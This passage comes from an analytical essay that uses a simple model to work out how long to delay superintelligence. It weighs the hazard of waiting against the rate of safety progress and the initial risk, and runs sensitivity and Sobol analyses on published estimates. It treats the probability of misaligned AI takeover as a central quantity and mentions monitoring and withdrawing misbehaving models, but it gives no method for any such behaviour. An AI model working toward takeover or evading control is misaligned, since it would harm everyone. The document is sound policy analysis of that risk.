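| 50% | 3.5% | 1.5 years | 3.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 8 months | 12 months | 13 months |

At the slowest rate of progress, the model recommends launching a system that is 90% likely to kill everyone, because waiting a year would lower that risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one person in 40 would die in the meantime. At the fastest rate, with the same concern for people now alive, it recommends holding back a system with a 1% risk. The stopping risk is therefore weak evidence of an author's caution unless one also knows the assumed rate of progress.

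Using a single hazard of 2.5% probably makes Bostrom's delays too short, because the death rate in the next few years will be closer to the present 0.8%. If the rate stayed at 0.8%, the delay from a 50% initial risk with 10% progress would be nearly 19 years instead of nine. Since the rate will rise, the right delay is somewhere between the two.

Including the risk of extinction changes the delay much less. A global catastrophe would also kill people now alive, so a full count of their risk of death would add Binder's 0.1% to ordinary mortality. That would shorten the nine-year delay by less than four months.

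At an initial risk of 50%, Binder's numbers for humanity and Bostrom's numbers lead to delays that differ by 30 years, although their assumptions about safety progress are almost the same. Nearly all of the gap comes from the hazard of waiting, which Binder measures as the risk to humanity's survival and Bostrom as the risk of death for people alive now. Each could accept the other's figure as correct without changing his own recommended delay. Part of the gap is therefore ethical, because better data on pandemics or mortality could not settle which of these losses should determine the delay.

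The empirical part is also large, and better information could widen or narrow the gap. If the superforecasters are right that the non-AI extinction hazard is about 0.008% a year, the gap grows from 30 years to 55. If superintelligence did little about ageing, most of the deaths in Bostrom's hazard would no longer count against waiting, and the gap would narrow.

### A scenario for the last stage of AI development

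Gan's numbers are for a much shorter and more dangerous period. They come from judgements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If a regulator caps each company's risk on the advice of outside assessors, the chance falls to around 40%. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment.

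The judgements include no rate of safety progress, so Gan had to infer one. The calculation uses cumulative hazard. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.25), or 1.386, and a 40% chance to −ln(0.60), or 0.511. Gan assumes that the regulator's cap works like a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power, after which development goes ahead as before. If a month of research lowers all later hazard at a continuous rate σ, which Gan calls the yield, the pause multiplies the hazard of development by e^(−12σ). During the pause, however, the existing AI system is still running, with a starting hazard of 0.00235 a month. Gan therefore looks for the value of σ that satisfies

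(0.00235/σ) × (1 − e^(−12σ)) + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

The first term is the hazard from the existing system during the pause, and the second is the hazard from the development that follows. The solution is σ = 0.0861 a month. A year of research then multiplies the later hazard by 0.356, lowering it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds 0.018, which gives the required total of 0.511.

λ is 1.033 per year, so safety research removes 64% of the remaining risk each year. The hazard of waiting is 2.8% a year. The basic model holds this hazard constant, but in Gan's own model safety research also makes the existing system safer. With the scenario's initial risk of 75%, the best delay is 3.2 years.

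Gan's 2.8% hazard is the chance of losing control of the AI that is already in use. It is close to Bostrom's mortality rate only by coincidence, since it leaves out war, disease and old age. The figure comes from Gan's assumptions, not from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the second half of the capability range, and that half of the hazard at any moment comes from running the current system. The first assumption makes the early hazard low, so a flatter curve would give a higher hazard of waiting. Adding Bostrom's 2.5% for ordinary deaths would reduce the delay from 3.2 years to 2.6.

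The yield is harder to defend than the hazard, because it depends on treating the regulator's cap as a pause at the start. The AI Futures Project expects a cap to work in other ways too, by giving companies reason to choose safer designs, spend more on monitoring and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. The group also thinks extra time is most useful late in development, when more capable AI systems can help with the research, and criticises policies that gain most of their time early on. Gan attributes the whole fall from 75% to 40% to a year of ordinary safety research at the beginning, when the group would expect research to achieve least. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), that this modelling choice makes safety research productive. If the true yield were half as large, the best delay would be 5.2 years.

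Gan's yield also differs from λ in the basic model because it lowers the cumulative hazard, whereas λ lowers the probability of catastrophe. The two are nearly the same when risks are small, but not at 75%. A 64% cut in the cumulative hazard brings a 75% probability down to 39%, while a 64% cut in the probability itself would bring it down to 27%. Research therefore reduces risk more in the basic model than in Gan's. Fitting the basic model directly to the same judgements, so that a year's wait leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe overall, gives a λ of 0.67. The stopping risk is then 4.0%, and the best delay is 4.3 years.

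The rate of safety progress also depends on what a laboratory does during the pause. Gan's yield assumes that safety research receives 5% of computing power. If the laboratory also gave it the half of computing power that normally goes to making AI more capable, Gan's model implies that safety research would progress about 2.2 times as fast. The best delay from 75% would then fall from 3.2 years to 1.8.

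The 75% figure is at the pessimistic end of published opinion. In a companion paper, Gan treats it as the top of a range and also considers a scenario in which the risk at full speed is 25% and the pause lowers it to 10%. The basic model then gives a delay of 3.7 years, about five months longer than in the main scenario, even though the initial risk is lower. In Gan's model, a less dangerous development path also means a less dangerous system at the start, so the hazard of waiting falls to about 0.6% a year. The stopping risk falls with it, from 2.7% to 0.6%, and research takes slightly longer to reach that lower target.

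All of these delays are probably longer than the United States could manage alone. The AI Futures Project estimates China would catch up in about a year if American development halted, but thinks an international agreement could allow a delay of years and potentially decades.

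## How does the ratio of hazard to safety progress turn months into decades?

From an initial risk of 50%, the optimal delay is more than three times as long with Bostrom's parameters as with Gan's, although the two hazards are almost equal. The reason is clear when the delay is written as the number of times the transition risk has to halve before launch, multiplied by the time each halving takes.

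### Counting halvings

Multiplying the formula for the optimal delay by λ, and writing k for the hazard-to-progress ratio μ/λ, gives

λt* = ln[r0(1 + k) / k].

Neither side of the equation has units, and the right side depends only on the initial risk and the ratio k. Dividing the right side by ln 2 gives the number of times the risk must halve to fall from its initial level to the stopping risk, k/(1 + k). The chance of success under the best plan, e^(−kλt*)/(1 + k), also depends only on the initial risk and k. The table shows the number of halvings, the stopping risk and the chance of success for an initial risk of 50%.

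| Ratio, k | Stopping risk | Halvings worth waiting for | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.0 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 5.7 | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 2.5 | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.6 | 54.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Waiting is worthwhile only if k, the ratio of the hazard rate to the rate of safety progress, is below r0/(1 − r0), the odds of catastrophe today. If the risk today is 50%, the odds are even, so safety research has to reduce the risk at a proportional rate higher than the hazard rate. If the risk is 10%, the odds are one to nine, so that proportional rate has to be more than nine times the hazard rate.

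Societies with the same ratio can need delays of different lengths. Four societies with a ratio of 1/100 and an initial risk of 50% all need to halve the risk 5.7 times, but how long that takes depends on λ, the rate of safety progress.

| Safety progress, λ (per year) | Hazard, μ (per year) | Time per halving | Optimal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 69 years | 392 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 6.9 years | 39 years |
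| 1 | 1% | 8.3 months | 3.9 years |
| 4.6 | 4.6% | 1.8 months | 10 months |

All four societies launch at a risk of 1.0% and have a 95.2% chance of success, so the one that waits nearly four centuries ends up no safer than the one that waits ten months. It owes its success entirely to a lower hazard, while the fourth society owes its success entirely to faster research. The ratio alone cannot settle the date because it has no unit of time. If both rates are expressed per month instead of per year, each is twelve times smaller and their ratio is the same.

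Gan's parameters justify three times as many halvings as Bostrom's but less than a third of the waiting, because each halving takes much less time. With 10% yearly progress, Bostrom's ratio is 0.24, which makes 1.4 halvings worthwhile at 6.6 years each. Gan's ratio is 0.027, which makes 4.2 halvings worthwhile at eight months each.

### Changing only the hazard

With λ fixed, the delay changes with the logarithm of the hazard. At λ = 0.1 and an initial risk of 50%, the delay is 17 years for a hazard of 1% a year, 39 years for 0.1%, 62 for 0.01% and 85 for 0.001%. Each tenfold fall in the hazard lowers the stopping risk about tenfold, and research takes about 23 more years to reduce the risk to that level.

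This is why the delays in the previous section differ only by a factor of three, even though the estimates of non-AI extinction risk differ by a factor of almost a thousand. The delays still differ by 68 years because research at that rate is slow. At λ = 1, a tenfold disagreement about the hazard would change the date by only 2.3 years. People who expect fast safety research therefore have less need to agree about the dangers of waiting.

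The hazard matters more when the risk is already close to the stopping risk, as in Binder's numbers for a government. When the initial risk is 10%, doubling the hazard from 0.5% to 1% a year shortens the delay from 7.4 years to less than one.

### Changing only safety progress

Changing λ affects the delay quite differently. The next table keeps the hazard at 2.5% a year (the figure for ordinary mortality) and the initial risk at 50%.

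| Safety progress, λ (per year) | Halvings worth waiting for | Time per halving | Optimal delay | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0 | 28 years | None | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 17 years | 6.6 years | 52% |
| 0.083 | 1.1 | 8.4 years | 9.3 years | 61% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 8.3 months | 3.0 years | 90% |
| 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.8 months | 12 months | 97% |

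At λ = 0.025, a year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by no more than the hazard lowers it, so the society should launch at once. If research is slightly faster, some waiting is worthwhile, and the optimal delay grows quickly at first.

When research is already fast, speeding it up further keeps lowering the stopping risk, but not by enough to lengthen the wait. Doubling λ adds at most one halving worth waiting for, while every halving takes half as long. A society that would have waited for four halvings would now wait for nearly five, each half as long, so its wait would fall by almost 40%. For a society that would have waited for less than half a halving, the additional halving outweighs the faster pace, and the delay grows.

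The chance of success rises all the way down the table, so a short delay can occur with either a very high or a very low chance of success.

The basic model leaves out the years spent waiting, which becomes important in the slowest cases. Bostrom's model counts those years, so, unlike the basic model, it favours never launching a system that is 99% likely to kill everyone and cannot be made safer. In Bostrom's main case, launching immediately is better than never launching only if the risk is below about 97%.

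In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes what amounts to a move from slow to faster safety progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and researchers could have learned little about alignment by studying them. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the basic model, someone could consistently oppose a delay in 2023 and support one in 2026 without changing their estimate of the danger. If safety research became faster still, the same person should want a shorter delay.

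The effect of faster research also depends on the starting parameters. With Binder's numbers for humanity and an initial risk of 50%, doubling λ shortens the delay from 39 years to 23, and halving it lengthens the delay to 65. Bostrom's 10% yearly progress is close to the rate that gives the longest delay, so changing λ in either direction shortens the delay, from 9.1 years to 7.4 if λ is doubled and to 8.4 if it is halved.

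### The longest delay that steady progress can justify

Since the delay rises and then falls as λ increases, it has a maximum for any given hazard and initial risk. To find it, write x for λ/μ, so that

μt* = ln[r0(1 + x)] / x.

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x / (1 + x) = ln[r0(1 + x)].

The left side equals 1 − r*, and the right side equals λt*. Dividing both by λ gives the longest delay:

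t_max = 1 / (μ + λ) = r* / μ.

At the maximum, then, the cumulative hazard of the wait, μt*, is exactly equal to the risk of the launch that follows. Substituting 1/r* for 1 + x also gives an equation for the stopping risk at that point:

r* × e^(−r*) = r0 / e.

This equation has no solution in elementary functions, but it is easy to solve numerically. For initial risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, r* is about 0.04, 0.23 and 0.61, so the longest delays are about 0.04/μ, 0.23/μ and 0.61/μ. These delays occur when the rate of safety progress is 25, 3.3 and 0.64 times the hazard, respectively.

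| Hazard of waiting (per year) | Longest delay from 10% | Longest delay from 50% | Longest delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008% | 480 years | 2,900 years | 7,600 years |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 232 years | 608 years |
| 1% | 3.8 years | 23 years | 61 years |
| 2.5% | 1.5 years | 9.3 years | 24 years |

These limits are stricter than the ceiling in the derivation of the stopping rule (693 years for a hazard of 0.1% and an initial risk of 50%) because they apply only when research removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk. The ceiling allowed for any pattern of safety progress, including centuries of failure followed by sudden complete success.

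Some proposed delays can be ruled out without knowing how fast safety research progresses. Someone who counts only ordinary mortality, at 2.5% a year, and puts the risk of launching today at 10% cannot justify waiting more than about 18 months at any steady rate of safety progress. A supporter of a ten-year delay who accepts the 10% risk must believe the annual hazard, μ, is below 0.4%. Even if launching today were almost certain to cause catastrophe, the longest justifiable delay would be close to 1/μ, or 40 years with ordinary mortality.

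### Which rates would justify waiting until 2040?

One can also run the model backwards to find which rates would make a proposed delay optimal. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Rearranging the delay formula gives the hazard that makes a delay of t years optimal:

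μ = λ / (e^(λt) / r0 − 1).

For any rate of safety progress, there is a hazard that makes a given delay optimal, so the best delay alone cannot identify either rate. Suppose that the initial risk is 75%, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for development at full speed, and that the hazard is 2.5% a year. Ten years is then the best delay whether research cuts the risk by about 17% a year or by only 1.3%. Waiting ten years raises the chance of success from 25% to 69% with the faster progress, but to less than 27% with the slower.

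An estimate of the plan's chance of success settles which case applies. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, who wrote the plan with five others. He gives a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if companies race, and a 72% chance under Plan A. Only one pair of rates makes ten years the best delay and also raises the chance of success from 25% to 72%. The launch risk must fall by about 18% a year (a λ of about 0.20), and the hazard must be about 2.2% a year. The society would then launch after the risk had halved 2.9 times, to 10%.

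These rates are not very sensitive to the initial risk. According to Hamamoto, the plan's authors put the chance of a takeover in a race at 45% to 90%. If the chance of success stays at 72%, an initial risk of 45% gives a hazard of 1.9% and a λ of 0.12, while an initial risk of 90% gives a hazard of 2.3% and a λ of 0.23. The plan's expected success matters more. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the takeover risk at 7% with ten years of international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort on safety, which implies a λ of 0.39 and a hazard of 0.6%.

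The number of years to count as delay is less clear. Lifland estimates that takeoff, the period between an AI that automates coding and one capable of taking over, lasts about one year in a race and six under Plan A, so the delay would be five years instead of ten. With the same chances of success in half the time, the rate of safety progress doubles to 0.40 and the hazard rate doubles to 4.5%, so the ratio of hazard to safety progress stays at 0.11.

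The wait may also be longer than ten years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence. Waiting until 2040 would then mean a delay of about twelve years, which lowers both rates by a sixth, to 0.17 and 1.9%.

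The inferred λ probably overstates the effect of time alone, because the two futures that Lifland compares also differ in how much work goes into safety. Hamamoto lists 200 researcher-years of safety work in the race and a million under Plan A, which also makes nearly all AI research public. A society that waited ten years without the extra work and public research could expect slower progress on safety.

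A hazard of about 2% a year is close to ordinary mortality, but the arguments for Plan A do not depend mainly on ordinary deaths. This hazard is also about twenty times Binder's figure for human extinction. With a hazard of 0.1% and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay from 75% would be 25 years, putting the launch around 2055. The case against waiting beyond 2040 would therefore have to rest mainly on some other danger.

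Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes several dangers of going slowly. The greatest is that the agreement collapses and the race resumes. Arms control between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China could also hide about 1.5% of its computing power and use it to develop a dangerous military AI, though by the plan's calculations this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms could eventually let small laboratories build dangerous systems that inspectors would struggle to find.

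If an international agreement had a 3% or 4% chance of collapsing each year, and the race that followed ended in takeover three times out of four, that would be enough to produce a hazard of about 2%. A collapse rate of that size is plausible, but there are too few precedents to estimate it precisely. Alexander thinks other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would on their own justify a slightly longer wait, of decades rather than centuries. The 25-year result is consistent with this.

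A more durable agreement would therefore justify a longer delay. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter prefers a version that relies on tight limits on computing power, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone who trusts such a regime to last, and accepts the same rate of safety progress, should find 2040 too early.

### Which rates would justify 60 to 90 days?

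In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation to slow AI development. One would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

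If this were a single wait before launching superintelligence, safety research would have to be extremely fast. With an initial risk of 50% and a hazard of 2.5% a year, a 90-day delay is optimal at a λ of about 25, which means the risk halves every ten days. A 60-day delay is optimal at a λ of about 41, which means the risk halves every six days.

The waiting period would apply again to each new generation of models, so the total delay would be longer than 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations remain before the most dangerous stage. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add up to 84 days, and a 60-day wait to almost a year.

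The true delay is probably shorter than that, because companies could continue their research with the previous model, which would be only slightly less capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to calculate a total delay to superintelligence of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) similarly finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

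A total delay of 126 days still implies a very high λ, since from a 50% initial risk, with the hazard at 2.5%, the risk would have to halve every 15 days. Amodei's September essay suggests much slower progress. If an extra two years would "greatly reduce" the risk, and that means a tenfold reduction, λ is about 1.15 and the risk halves every seven months. At that rate, the best delay is 2.7 years from an initial risk of 50% and 1.3 years from 10%. Gould and Bostock make the related objection that Amodei's present proposals would not provide the extra year or two he asked for in the September essay.

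Four months could still be the right delay at that slower rate if the technology were already fairly safe or if waiting were much more dangerous. With a hazard of 2.5% a year, the initial risk would have to be about 3%. With an initial risk of 10%, the hazard would have to be about 8% a year, and with an initial risk of 50%, it would have to be 58%. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and for someone who regards that as a catastrophe, a delay by democratic countries alone might carry a hazard this large. But that hazard would be low while those countries kept their lead and rise sharply afterwards, so a constant rate would describe it poorly.

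Lifland expects slower safety progress than Amodei, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. At the λ of 0.20 inferred from Plan A, a tenfold reduction in risk takes 11.5 years instead of two. With an initial risk of 50% and a hazard of 2.5%, the best delay is 7.5 years, compared with 2.7 at Amodei's rate.

Repeated waits also raise the question of when in the sequence to wait. Suppose six generations remain and each carries a 5% risk. If safety research carries over from one generation to the next, a wait before the first lowers all six risks, while a wait of the same length before the last lowers only one. Both waits add the same hazard. If progress is steady, as the basic model assumes, it would therefore be better to do all the waiting at the start. Equal waits before every generation make sense only if each new model lets researchers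 learn something they could not have learned from the previous one.

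## Which input contributes most to the spread?

Over the ranges examined here, the rate of safety progress contributes most to the spread in recommended delays. The hazard of waiting comes second, and the initial risk a distant third. But more than a third of the spread comes from inputs acting together, and the ranking depends on which input values a person considers plausible. For someone who counts only ordinary deaths among people now alive, the initial risk moves from last to first.

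### Small changes around one set of numbers

A local sensitivity measures how much an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Because the inputs have different units, equal proportional changes are the easiest to compare. This means differentiating the delay with respect to the natural logarithm of each input. An increase of one unit on this scale multiplies the input by about 2.7, and a 10% increase in the input is about a tenth of a unit.

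The table starts from an initial risk of 50% and a λ of 0.1. The base case uses Binder's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year and gives a best delay of 39.2 years. Replacing that hazard with ordinary mortality, at 2.5% a year, shortens the best delay to 9.2 years.

| Input | Change in delay per unit of log input | Value at a hazard of 0.1% | Value at a hazard of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk, r0 | 1/λ | +10.0 years | +10.0 years |
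| Hazard of waiting, μ | −1/(λ + μ) | −9.9 years | −8.0 years |
| Safety progress, λ | 1/(λ + μ) − t* | −29.3 years | −1.2 years |

In the base case, raising the initial AI risk by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, adds about 11 months to the delay, the time it takes research to remove the extra risk. Raising the hazard, the danger from everything other than AI, by a tenth shortens the delay by almost the same amount. If both rise by a tenth, the best launch date moves by only four days, so people who disagree about both dangers can still agree on when to launch.

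Raising λ by a tenth shortens the delay by 2.7 years, about three times the effect of either other input. The formula for λ has two parts because faster research has opposing effects. It lowers the stopping risk, which adds 9.9 years per unit, and shortens the halvings, which removes 39.2. At a hazard of 2.5%, λ has the smallest effect of the three inputs. The two parts are then +8.0 and −9.2, which nearly cancel because the starting point is close to the rate of progress that gives the longest delay.

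These slopes are reliable only for small changes. In the base case, the slope for λ implies that research ten times slower would lengthen the delay from 39 years to 107, but the model's actual result is 170 years.

### One input at a time

The published numbers differ by far more than a tenth, so the next step is to move each input across a wide range while holding the other two fixed. The ranges, which cover most of the estimates collected earlier, are 0.01% to 2.5% a year for the hazard, 0.01 to 1 for λ, and 10% to 90% for the initial risk.

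| Input varied | Delay, starting from a hazard of 0.1% | Delay, starting from a hazard of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress, 0.01 to 1 | 170 years falling to 6 | 0 rising to 9.3 years, then falling to 3.0 |
| Hazard, 0.01% to 2.5% | 62 years falling to 9 | 62 years falling to 9 |
| Initial risk, 10% to 90% | 23 years rising to 45 | 0 rising to 15 years |

Starting from the base case, varying λ changes the delay by 164 years, compared with 53 for the hazard and 22 for the initial risk. Starting from a hazard of 2.5%, the hazard has the largest effect, still 53 years, followed by the initial risk at 15 and λ at 9.

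The delay is nine years at the starting value of λ, peaks at 9.3 years when λ is about 0.083, and falls to zero at the slow end of the range and three years at the fast end. Checking only the two ends would give an even lower figure for λ's effect, three years at most. Tornado charts, which show how far the output moves when each assumption goes up or down by a fixed amount, can miss a peak in the middle of the range.

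In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) criticise varying one input at a time. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that about a third relied on this method. They consider it adequate only for linear models, in which an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. They think modellers prefer it partly because any change in the output must come from the input that was varied, and partly because modellers trust their baseline values and don't want to move far from them.

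Their main objection is geometric and comes from an earlier paper, *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points visited lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only about 0.25% of the space, and the analysis leaves the rest unexplored.

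The geometric objection matters here even with only three inputs. Changing one input at a time from the base case covers seven combinations, which give optimal delays of 6 to 170 years. When the inputs also change together, the optimal delay ranges from zero, meaning immediate launch, to 451 years.

### All combinations of three values

The following table gives the best delay in years for every combination of three hazards, three rates of safety progress and three initial risks.

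| Hazard, μ (per year) | Safety progress, λ (per year) | Delay from 10% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 231 | 392 | 451 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 46 | 62 | 68 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 9.5 | 170 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 23 | 39 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 2.5% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 2.5% | 0.1 | 0 | 9.2 | 15 |
| 2.5% | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

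The mean delay is 69 years, but the median is 9.5, because a few combinations give very long delays. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is about 14,050. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 119 years.

To find how much of this variance comes from λ alone, take the average of the nine delays at each value of λ. The averages are 167, 34 and 5.6 years. Their own variance is

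[(167.4 − 69.1)² + (34.2 − 69.1)² + (5.6 − 69.1)²] / 3 ≈ 4,970,

which is 35% of the total. The same calculation for the other inputs gives the rest of the table.

| Source of variation | Average delay at the low, middle and high value | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress, λ | 167, 34 and 5.6 years | 4,970 | 35% |
| Hazard, μ | 142, 59 and 6.2 years | 3,110 | 22% |
| Initial risk, r0 | 36, 77 and 95 years | 600 | 4% |
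| Interactions | | 5,370 | 38% |

Interaction between inputs, the variation that appears only when two or more change together, contributes more to the spread than any single input does.

The two longest delays, 392 and 451 years, account for about two thirds of the total variance, so the shares could depend heavily on whether such long delays are taken literally. With delays capped at 100 years, λ still contributes 35% of the variance, while the hazard's share rises to 31% and the share from interactions falls to 28%.

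### Sobol indices

The shares in the table are a simple case of Sobol indices. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved that a function of several inputs can be split into a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on. When the inputs vary independently, the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the function's output. Each index is the variance of one part divided by that total.

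The first-order index of an input x is the share it explains on its own:

S = Var(E[t* | x]) / Var(t*).

The inner expression, E[t* | x], is the average delay when x is fixed and everything else varies. The total index adds all the interactions that involve x:

T = E[Var(t* | all inputs except x)] / Var(t*).

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress, λ | 35% | 72% |
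| Hazard, μ | 22% | 55% |
| Initial risk, r0 | 4% | 14% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both. Sobol′ (2001) warns in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* that ranking inputs by their first-order indices is not enough when those indices add up to much less than one. For example, two chemical elements might each have little effect on an output that depends heavily on a compound of both. Here the first-order indices add up to only 0.62, but the first-order and total indices rank the inputs in the same order.

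The first-order index also measures how much the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned the input's exact value. The actual change depends heavily on what that value is. Learning that λ is 1 would narrow the delay to between one and nine years, but learning that it is 0.01 would raise the standard deviation from 119 years to 164.

### Why the interaction is so large

Of the 38 percentage points due to interaction, 29 come from the hazard and the rate of progress, λ, changing together. With an initial risk of 50%, lowering the hazard from 2.5% to 0.01% lengthens the delay by 5.5 years if λ is 1, by 53 years if it is 0.1, and by 392 years if it is 0.01. The hazard's effect therefore can't be given as a single number of years without first choosing a value for λ.

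The delay is the number of halvings multiplied by the time each one takes. That time varies a hundredfold with λ, so any disagreement about the other two inputs changes the delay more when research is slow than when it is fast.

When the calculation is repeated for the number of halvings instead of the number of years, interactions fall from 38% of the variance to 3%, so most of the interaction comes from converting halvings into years. The remaining 3% comes from the combinations in which immediate launch is best, where the number of halvings cannot go below zero. For halvings, the hazard is the most influential input, with 52% of the variance, followed by λ with 36% and the initial risk with 9%.

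### How the ranking depends on the ranges

Sobol indices require a probability distribution for every input. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, point out that analysts usually have to choose these distributions from limited data or knowledge. Their method tests how far the indices move when the distributions change. A related paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), cites work in which changing the distributions altered the ranking of the inputs.

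The grid weights the three values of each input equally, although nobody has shown that a λ of 0.01 is as likely as 0.1. The next table gives the shares for narrower sets of values.

| Values included | Safety progress | Hazard | Initial risk | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 combinations | 35% | 22% | 4% | 38% |
| Hazards of 0.01% and 0.1% only | 61% | 9% | 7% | 23% |
| Hazard of 2.5% only | 10% | Fixed | 55% | 35% |
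| λ of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, other values unchanged | 23% | 54% | 8% | 16% |

Someone who cares only about human extinction can ignore the 2.5% hazard. Safety progress then accounts for most of the spread, and a tenfold disagreement about the extinction hazard accounts for less than a tenth of it. For someone who counts only ordinary deaths among people now alive, the hazard is fairly well documented, and the initial risk contributes most to the spread. The spread is also much smaller in this case, with a standard deviation of about eight years instead of 134.

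If λ varies only fourfold, between 0.05 and 0.2, the hazard becomes the main source of disagreement. An analyst can therefore make almost any input look more or less important by widening or narrowing its range. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether authors have inflated or deflated the uncertainty in their inputs, because an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of answers.

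*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing mathematical models used in policy, advises treating the choice of scenario as one more variable instead of repeating the analysis for each scenario, so that authors can't hide uncertainty in that choice. The full grid follows this advice, but it also mixes two moral views in proportions that few people would accept as their own. A person who has decided whose loss counts will learn more from the row that matches that decision.

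### How the ranking depends on the question

The next table keeps all 27 combinations and changes only the output.

| Output | Safety progress | Hazard | Initial risk | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best delay in years | 35% | 22% | 4% | 38% |
| Risk at launch | 20% | 32% | 4% | 44% |
| Chance of success | 20% | 36% | 10% | 34% |

The initial risk affects the risk at launch only when launching immediately is best. This happens in three combinations, which account for all of the initial risk's 4% share of the spread.

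The hazard affects both the risk at launch and the chance of success more than λ does. Long waits make the best launch dates differ widely, but when the hazard is low, even a very long wait usually ends in success. In the 392-year case, the chance of success is still 95%. With the same λ and initial risk but a hazard of 2.5%, the society launches at once and has a 50% chance of success. However, success at 2.5% means that a particular person now alive survives, so the comparison again mixes two kinds of loss.

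A government choosing what to do this year may not even need to know how long the delay should be. In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) use a Swiss search for a nuclear waste site to show how the factors that most affect an estimate can differ from those that most affect a decision. Some geological factors might greatly change the estimated chance that erosion will expose the waste without changing which of three sites is best. Others might have a smaller effect on the estimate but be more likely to change the choice. Straub and colleagues argue that further study should concentrate on the factors that could change the choice.

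All three combinations that favour immediate launch have a hazard of 2.5%. At a hazard of 0.1% or less, waiting is better in all 18 combinations. A person concerned with extinction therefore does not need to know λ to decide whether to launch today or wait, even though λ accounts for most of the spread in their launch date. The margin is narrow in one case, with a hazard of 0.1% and an initial risk of 10%, where waiting stops being worthwhile if λ falls below 0.009, just under the lowest value in the grid.

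For someone who counts only ordinary deaths, λ can change whether to wait today. At an initial risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 0.025. At 10%, λ must exceed 0.225, meaning research must remove at least a fifth of the remaining risk each year. At 90%, waiting is best at all three values of λ in the grid.

### Which input could research narrow?

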